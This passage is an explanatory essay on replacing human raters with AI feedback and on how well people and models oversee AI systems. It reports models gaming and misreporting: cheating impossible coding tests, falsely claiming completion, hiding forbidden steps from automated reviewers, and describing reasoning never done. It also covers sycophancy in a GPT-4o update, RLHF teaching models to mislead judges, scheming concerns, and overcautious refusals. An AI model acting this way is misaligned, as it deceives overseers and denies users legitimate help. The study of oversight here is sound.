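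Evaluators judged 88% of answers from the model trained on AI feedback to be harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human feedback and 64% for the starting model. But this measure doesn't include usefulness, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. On summaries, the AI labels matched human choices 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% agreement that earlier researchers had found between people. This comparison favours the AI labeller, because it was tested only on pairs where the human raters had been confident. Agreement was lower for conversation, at no more than 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Yet people liked the models trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels, perhaps because many of the disagreements were over answers of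 similar quality.

Lee and colleagues want trained human experts, rather than AI, to remain the gold standard for labeling in fields such as medicine, law and employment, because a model's biases can pass into the preferences it gives and then into the model trained on them.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined where the gains from AI feedback come from in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. In a common recipe at the time, a model first learned to imitate answers by GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The preference stage usually helped a great deal, in some cases by more than ten percentage points. But when the models imitated GPT-4's answers instead, imitation alone matched or beat the full recipe for every base model tested. Much of the gain attributed to feedback had come from using a stronger model for the preferences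 than for the answers.

If anything, the test favored AI feedback, because the same model supplied the preferences and judged the final answers. But a stronger teacher can't explain all of Lee and colleagues' results. In one experiment, a model scored the answers of an exact copy of itself while the copy trained, and people preferred the trained copy's conversation to the original's 66% of the time.

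Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their finding to human feedback. A major reason for collecting comparisons is that people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. For a model, writing an answer may take less computation than comparing two, since there is less text to read. Replacing human raters with a model but keeping the rest of the procedure may therefore preserve a design that made sense only for people.

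A model can also judge far more often than people can. The usual reward model learns from answers written early in training and becomes less reliable as the language model changes. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by asking people for comparisons throughout training. With AI feedback, a developer can have a model score every new answer. When Lee and colleagues did this for summaries, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on labels from a model of the same size.

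### Sending the difficult cases to people

Developers can combine human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues tried this but found no improvement over human labels alone. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had more success by choosing which comparisons people should label.

The researchers first had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o. Strong agreement suggested that a pair was easy and its label correct. Where the reward model strongly disagreed, the researchers reversed the label without human review. People labeled a group of doubtful pairs near the bottom of the ranking. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the easy pairs and the human-labeled pairs, repeating each human-labeled pair several times to give it more weight, and ran the process again.

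With human labels for 6% of a conversation dataset, agreement with human preferences on new pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. On summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the different sets of labels and measured how often each one's answers beat those of the starting model:

| Source of labels | Conversation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
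| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The judge in these contests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures don't directly measure what people would prefer. The same number of human labels achieved much less on random pairs, which suggests that it matters a great deal which pairs humans label. Xu and colleagues think their method beat the fully human dataset because it left out doubtful pairs, which raters often mislabel.

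The small share of human labels was still essential. In five rounds without any human labels, accuracy on conversation rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, it reached 87.7% in the same number of rounds. Without those labels, repeating the process gave the models no new information about people's preferences.

This method can miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, which matters for safety. It looks for labels that do not fit the general pattern, but a consistent mistake becomes part of the pattern, so the affected pairs look easy. To guard against this, people check a sample of the easy pairs that amounts to less than 0.1% of the data. Xu and colleagues found no major mismatch in their experiments. A sample that small is good for revealing that a model has misunderstood the whole task, but it could easily miss an error confined to a rare kind of request.

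Other researchers divide the work differently. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a small model on labelled comparisons, then uses it to label a much larger set. The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recent work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, including mathematical guarantees for recovering people's real preferences.

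### What AI companies disclose

It is hard to tell how much of this research AI companies have adopted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also states that post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should behave. But its description of the training process doesn't give the share of judgements that came from people.

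OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also gives no figures for how much of the data came from people and how much from models. It lists synthetic data from several of the company's earlier models, as well as data from staff, vendors, experienced professionals and users of products such as ChatGPT. Some of the synthetic examples are for safety and instruction following, which human labellers might otherwise have covered.

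Whoever or whatever does the scoring strongly influences the finished model. OpenAI lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the reasons GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. Both companies evidently still pay people to produce training data, but an outsider cannot tell whether those people make most of the judgements or only a small number that models then extend.

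### From judging cases to writing rules

As models take over the labelling, people shift from judging particular answers to writing the principles, tests and rubrics that models use to judge them. Bai and colleagues see this as a gain in openness, because anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, even if a company publishes them. They also point out that developers can't avoid choosing some principles, which may stay hidden if they aren't written down. The earlier instruction for raters to choose the more harmless answer was one such principle, and it had taught the model to be evasive.

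But a rule that is easy to read can still have an unclear effect. If a principle favors the "less harmful" answer, what counts as harm still depends on the feedback model. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used to revise answers, the harmlessness scores barely changed. This suggests that much of the effect came from the model's existing idea of harm, so someone who read only the constitution would learn less about the training than they might expect.

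Consistency is another advantage, with similar limits. A feedback model can apply the same wording to its hundred-thousandth pair without getting tired. But it may still favour an answer because of its position in the pair, and *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that separate ratings and direct rankings conflicted in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. A model that applies one question consistently can therefore still give a different verdict when a developer asks in another way.

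The clearest benefit for workers is that fewer need to read disturbing material. In the 2022 experiment, a model compared 182,831 pairs of answers to hostile prompts that raters would otherwise have read. Constitutional AI did not remove this work completely, because crowdworkers wrote many of the prompts. Anthropic still buys adversarial testing from data platforms, and its contracts with them include wellness standards for the workers.

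Writing rules also gives a few people much more influence. One rater affects a single comparison among many thousands, while someone who writes a principle can affect all of them. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles ad hoc for research and suggest that a wider group should develop future versions. Without such a group, moving from labels to rules replaces the judgements of many contractors with those of a few employees.

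Human and AI feedback differ most in cases the rules did not foresee. In one hypothetical case, an elderly woman has forgotten her wifi password and her medical alarm has gone offline. She asks a neighbour to restore the connection, and the neighbour asks a chatbot how. One answer explains how to reset the router, and another refuses because breaking into someone's network is wrong. A feedback model asked to choose the less harmful answer might pick the refusal because the request resembles the one about hacking. It could then repeat the mistake on every similar request while the procedure continued as normal.

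A rater might see at once that the refusal is absurd. Her choice would enter the training data even if she couldn't state a better rule and nobody at the company heard about the problem. This is an advantage of judging individual cases, but it depends on how much freedom she has. She might follow her instructions exactly, and a choice between A and B gives her no way to report that the instructions are wrong. Christiano and colleagues' contractors could mark a pair as impossible to compare, but the system then left that pair out of the data.

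In the Constitutional AI experiment, the researchers noticed an unforeseen fault in the model's answers. After too much training, the model became overly harsh in some replies and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to others. The scoring had rewarded these habits or at least failed to prevent them. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Unlike a rater, they could correct the rule itself, but only after the fault had appeared in a trained model.

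Models can also help notice unusual behaviour in training. During the development of Claude Opus 5, an earlier Claude model summarised about 1.5 million training episodes, more than any team of people could have read, and picked out recurring or unusual behaviour. Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. The review found that Opus 5 sometimes guessed an answer, mostly in mathematics, and then described reasoning it had never carried out. A program that checks only the final answer would give a lucky guess full marks.

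Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise the part of the constitution that requires it to obey certain hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. The criticism doesn't change the rule, and someone at the company still has to decide whether the criticism has merit.

People in this arrangement rely on models to flag problems. They can investigate a strange pattern in a summary, but they are unlikely to learn of a fault that the summarising model shares or treats as normal. Human raters also have blind spots, and a model can learn to mislead them, but they at least see some of the answers themselves.

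## What an independent human judgement adds

A second checker helps only with the faults that the first one misses. Two checkers are independent if one is no more likely to miss a fault that the other missed than to miss any other fault. Their errors are correlated if they miss the same faults more often than they would by chance. A person who is less accurate overall than an AI judge may still be a better second checker than another AI judge, as long as she misses different faults.

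### How often two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share p of all faults, and that a fault gets through only if both miss it. For each fault, give a checker a 1 for missing it and a 0 for catching it. These numbers have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation r between the two checkers is their covariance divided by that variance, and the covariance is the probability that both miss, minus p². Rearranging gives:

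probability that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If r is 0, the checkers are independent and the result is p². If r is 1, the result is p, so the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

If two AI judges each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss a given fault with probability 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. If a person who misses 30% of faults replaces the second judge, and her errors are independent of the remaining AI's, that probability falls to 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. Fewer than half as many faults get through, even though she misses three times as many as the AI judge she replaced.

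This advantage depends on how independent she really is. When the two miss rates differ, and the second is q, the formula becomes:

probability that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

In the example, the person is a better second checker than the AI only if the correlation between her errors and the first judge's is below about 0.25. Their errors are unlikely to be completely independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. If every checker catches the obvious half of all faults and misses a random 20% of the subtle half, each misses 10% overall. Two such checkers would both miss 2% of faults, compared with 1% if their errors were uncorrelated. This is a correlation of 0.11, even though their errors on the subtle faults are independent.

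The formula also assumes that one objection is enough to stop an output, a rule that increases false alarms. If the AI wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs and the person independently rejects 10%, together they will reject 14.5%. A reviewer who rejected everything would miss no faulty outputs, so a low miss rate alone doesn't make a second checker worth having.

### Whether AI judges share their mistakes

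Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance, but they did so 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

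Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. This complicates choosing a panel of AI judges, since the most accurate models are the obvious choices.

These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the r in the formula, but they do show how a judge can fail. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, it gave credit for every mistake it shared with them. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

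Accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, and a fair measure of similarity has to allow for this. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an existing measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

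similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. Earlier researchers had found that models favour their own answers, and a common remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favoured other models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model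 51%.

The same study compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, AI judges will become less independent as they improve. The study doesn't establish why this happens. It measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and the models it tested are now old.

More recently, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety-related tasks to people and to models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini families in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, as in the example above. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, so people were more independent than a second model but far from fully independent.

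With a correlation of 0.41, the person who misses 30% of faults and the AI judge would now together miss 8.6%, which is worse than the 6.4% for two AI judges. To do as well as the second AI judge, she would have to miss no more than about 17%. If she were as accurate as the AI, the pair would miss 4.7%. These figures are a rough guide, because the people and models in the study were wrong about a third of the time and the correlation may differ where mistakes are rarer. Still, they suggest that a person has to be reasonably good at the task, as well as different from the model, to be a better second checker than another AI judge.

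### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models may also come to resemble each other because developers train them on each other's output. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case of this called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student sometimes expressed a preference for cats too, although its training data from the teacher included neither the instruction nor any mention of an animal.

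A person inspecting the numbers would presumably find nothing wrong, so human review of the training data would be no protection. She would be more likely to notice the change by talking to the student.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instruction that preceded each conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", but in only 13% when the researchers left out that instruction. The untrained model did so in 9%.

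*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two unrelated model families, Qwen and OLMo, and found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between them in either direction. But Cloud and colleagues had found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's models, and the company doesn't publish the details of how its fine-tuning service works. The evidence gives developers a reason to avoid a judge that shares a base model with the system it judges, though it doesn't show that hidden traits spread widely through AI-generated data.

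### Misleading safety research without sabotage

Shared mistakes would be particularly dangerous in research on whether an AI system is safe. Carlsmith worried about automating that research partly because a scheming model might sabotage it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could go badly wrong even if no model is scheming.

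In one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to make the next one safe. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

Their argument begins with the fact that nobody can measure a model's safety directly. A developer can't release a possibly dangerous model just to see whether it does harm, so researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about. People often get such judgements wrong and have no answer key to correct them. Agents that learn from human approval will learn to produce research that looks right to people, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

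Scientists usually find such mistakes in the end. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until later experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But if a safety assessment is wrong, the first clear evidence might be harm done by a model the developer has already deployed.

An assessment can also be wrong even if every study in it is correct. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten studies each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is not scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption and in effect repeat a single finding, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33%. A reviewer could check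 each study carefully and still not notice that the ten should count as one.

Human researchers can make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues think it will be worse with agents. Copies of one model share weights and training, and they can produce far more papers than a reviewer has time to compare. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model. In the long run, agents may use arguments that no person can follow.

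Most of this is argument rather than experiment, though the paper cites evidence that current models produce misleading work. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. But these cases were caught, so they are weak evidence that agents' errors will go undetected. The findings on correlated errors support the paper's premise that models share more than they appear to, but mainly for questions with a known answer.

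*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* limits its agents to faults that benchmarks can measure. Even with that limit, monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to pass an automated review. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the code, so the reviewer probably shared many of the researcher's blind spots, and the true rate of cheating could be higher.

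Other safeguards in that study did not depend on the reviewer's judgement. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing one benchmark, and a separate program ran the tests. A check can be independent without being human, and a good test, where one exists, may be more reliable than a person or a second model.

Somebody has to decide whether a safety test is good. *Automation collapse*, an essay on automated safety research, argues that experiments cannot replace this judgement. If people accept a safety method invented by an AI because it passed their experiments, they need an argument that those experiments would have exposed an unsafe model. They can write that argument themselves or check one written by an AI, but checking the argument may be as hard as checking the method.

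Bowkis and colleagues want new methods for supervising agents on questions that people judge badly, but they do not conclude that people should do all the research themselves. They point out that human reviewers share biases too, and they doubt that better training or more structured discussion among reviewers would be enough.

### When people share the same mistake

The formula applies to people as well as to models. If human reviewers all miss the same kind of error, ten of them may be little better than one. Training a model on human approval also rewards the errors that reviewers miss.

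In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the story answers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

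After the models' training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, depending on the experiment, but the work was hardly more accurate. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18 percentage points. The story model had learned to invent or select evidence for its answers, while the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try.

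The programming task also shows that human judges can make the same mistakes. Their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether a program was correct, but 0.63 with each other. If their mistakes had been independent, the verdicts of two judges this accurate would have had a correlation of about 0.24. They evidently agreed on many wrong verdicts, probably because they relied on the same few simple tests.

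However, a critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raises serious doubts about the main result. It found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding convincing. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

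The critics repeated one version of the story experiment with the full stories and a newer model that could read them. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model had no apparent need to mislead anyone. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study or retest the other versions. They still think training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people, but they think the published results greatly overstate the effect.

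The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It does much less to weaken the finding that people are easy to mislead, because the human judges had the full story in front of them. But they had only about three minutes, and the average story, at about 5,000 tokens, would take around 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They therefore had to rely heavily on the model's own argument.

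A person can therefore lose her independence from a model during training. If she is one of the raters whose approval the model learns to win, her verdict on the finished model is no longer a separate check. Using a different person may not solve the problem, since the judges in this study had not supplied the training signal and were still misled in the same ways. An expert with enough time, or a reviewer who uses different methods, would be a better choice.

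### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model flattering users and even "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

Human feedback had contributed to the fault. The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the model learned to give more of them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

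Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. None of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

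OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

People helped cause this failure as well as correct it, so it would be misleading to describe it as a machine's mistake that human judgement fixed. Averaging ratings from many users cancels out errors that point in different directions, but it could not correct for a liking for flattery that many of them shared, which pushed the model one way. The trial had the same weakness, because it also measured whether users liked the model.

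The testers were more independent than users because they compared the model's behaviour with how OpenAI wanted it to behave, whereas a user was judging an answer to her own question. But their warning was vague. According to OpenAI, none explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company also doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they do so before most launches, their unease about this one is weaker evidence that they can spot a bad model.

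OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the figures look good, giving hands-on testing more weight, and adding tests for sycophancy. Those tests should catch the same fault more reliably than a tester's impression would, but human judgement was most useful earlier, when people had to recognise the problem before anyone could test for it.

### When people and AI do better together

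Having a person work with an AI system gives worse results, on average, than using whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which draws on more than 100 experiments. Combinations scored 0.23 below the better of the two in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely scores vary. The combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI when the AI was stronger.

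The same researchers published a much larger analysis in October 2026, limited to generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. But in the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. A company that compares assisted employees only with unassisted ones could therefore see a large improvement without learning that the AI would have done better alone.

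Combinations of people and AI did better when each took different parts of the task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers for the analysis. The researchers checked small samples themselves and had a model from another family check more, but they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

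Neither analysis focuses on checking AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Shi and colleagues did, with 3,957 questions about matters such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, mostly treating the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict. The human and AI verdicts were about equally accurate, but often on different questions:

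| Who was right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both people and Sonnet | 49.8% |
| Only people | 12.7% |
| Only Sonnet | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

If someone could always tell whether to believe people or Sonnet, accuracy would rise from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. On the questions held back for testing, the same perfect choice between people and a model would give 78–79%, compared with 75% between Sonnet and Gemini. People therefore had more to add than a second model, but only by three or four points, and the researchers had chosen tasks that were difficult for a model. People may add less on tasks where models rarely fail.

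Shi and colleagues could not find a reliable way to choose between the human and AI answers. They tried several rules on 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source. Confidence was a poor guide. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the correct answer had the higher stated confidence only about 73% of the time.

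Giving people help from an AI made their judgements less independent. In one arrangement, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. In another, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The effect on overall accuracy was small, but the raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes:

| | Sonnet's suggested answers | Gemini's divided task |
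|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Raters with help did better on questions that the model had already got right, where their agreement added nothing. They did worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans, identifying 90% without help, 81% with Sonnet's suggestions and 85% with Gemini's. The researchers caution that comparing these conditions does not establish that the help caused the differences. But the pattern is a good reason to measure how many of a model's mistakes reviewers correct, since their overall accuracy can rise while that number falls.

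How AI helps people seems to matter. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on fact-checking by Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which found that people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. Another promising approach is to record a person's judgement before she sees the AI's. Either approach would let her use information the model finds without starting from its conclusion.

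A developer could also send every disagreement between the person and the model for closer review, rather than decide in advance which to trust. In Shi and colleagues' data, exactly one of the two was right on 28% of the questions, so at least that share would need review. This approach would still miss mistakes when the person and the model chose the same wrong answer.

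## Why a person who is present may not be watching

A person who makes different mistakes from a model is a useful second checker only if she looks at the work. Long before AI agents existed, researchers in aviation and industry found that people who supervise a reliable machine often stop looking. They use the term *automation complacency* for reduced checking of an automated system that usually works, and *automation bias* for following an automated recommendation over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

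Suppose a coding agent asks an engineer for permission to delete some old backups, but its command contains a mistake that would delete the current ones too. She shows complacency if she approves the command without reading it because the last two hundred were fine. She shows automation bias if she reads it, thinks the folder name looks wrong, and approves it anyway because the agent sounds sure.

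Fatigue can lead to the same approval, but it builds up over hours of work regardless of the system's record, and rest cures it. Complacency depends on how the system has behaved, so the engineer may be just as complacent after a weekend off.

Rational trust is harder to tell apart from complacency, because checking takes time that she could spend on something else. An action is worth checking when:

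chance of a fault × chance of catching it × cost of the fault > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of faults. If one action in 20 is faulty, checking saves time on average when a fault would take more than 12.5 minutes to repair. If only one in 200 is faulty, the repair would have to take more than about two hours. An engineer who stops checking small edits after her agent has become ten times more reliable may be making a sensible choice, and the few faults she misses don't prove that she is complacent. A better sign of complacency is that she ignores the stakes, giving the deletion of a database the same half-second glance as a spelling correction.

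### What automation leaves people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control and aircraft. She wrote that designers who try to eliminate human operators still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, operators have to watch the system and take over when it fails. They have almost nothing to do most of the time, then face the hardest part of the job at short notice and perhaps out of practice.

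People are also bad at watching. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog summary of Bainbridge's paper of the same title, includes a passage in which she cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the source instead, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarm stops working.

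In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Participants in a flight simulator had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system handled engine faults, and they were supposed to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between higher and lower for others.

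After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied. But when watching the engines was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the faults, but when they had other work to do, they gave less attention to a system with constant reliability.

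This matters for AI agents because their users nearly always have other things to do, and being able to do them while the agent runs is a large part of its appeal. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user has to pursue her own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. Developers want their systems to behave consistently, and a more predictable agent makes fewer mistakes. But the experiment implies that its users may become worse at noticing the ones that remain.

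### Faults that hardly ever happen

Rarity can cause people to miss things even when they have nothing else to do. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave up searching sooner.

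This is compatible with the flight simulator results. People who only had to watch did very well there, but they had plenty of failures to find. The automation Parasuraman and colleagues used missed one fault in eight on its better setting and nearly half on its worse one. The user of a good coding agent faces both problems, because she is busy and the faults are rare.

A fault in a picture also stays the same when the searcher looks again, but an agent's faulty command may look exactly like a sound one unless the reviewer remembers what the agent did twenty steps earlier. Miss rates from visual search are therefore probably a poor guide to miss rates in code review, though the direction of the effect is more likely to be the same.

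In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Practice does not cure complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A company therefore can't expect to solve the problem by hiring senior reviewers or reminding everyone to read carefully.

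An automated aid may even harm experts' performance more than other people's. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional readers examined mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six is a small group, but the result makes sense if the best readers could spot cancers that the aid missed, but relied on it anyway.

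### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in its 2019 report that the employee's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked back at the road about a second before the impact.

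The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The crash investigators gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage.

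Looking at a phone for much of a drive is worse than ordinary complacency, and Uber's rules forbade it. But Uber relied on one person to stay alert through long, uneventful trips and seldom checked whether she did. It had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, which left her as the remaining safeguard. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

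### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Until this year, Claude Code normally asked its users to approve commands and changes to files. Many looked for ways around the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools to limit the damage they can do, and a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions" that turns the prompts off. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything.

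Pressure to clear a queue helps explain this. The prompts could require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often while the user was busy, and the agent could not continue until she answered. A user who wants to get her own work done has a strong incentive to click "yes".

Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear. This figure alone is weak evidence about how carefully they read, because most of the commands were probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them. To test how carefully users read, Anthropic needed commands it knew to be dangerous.

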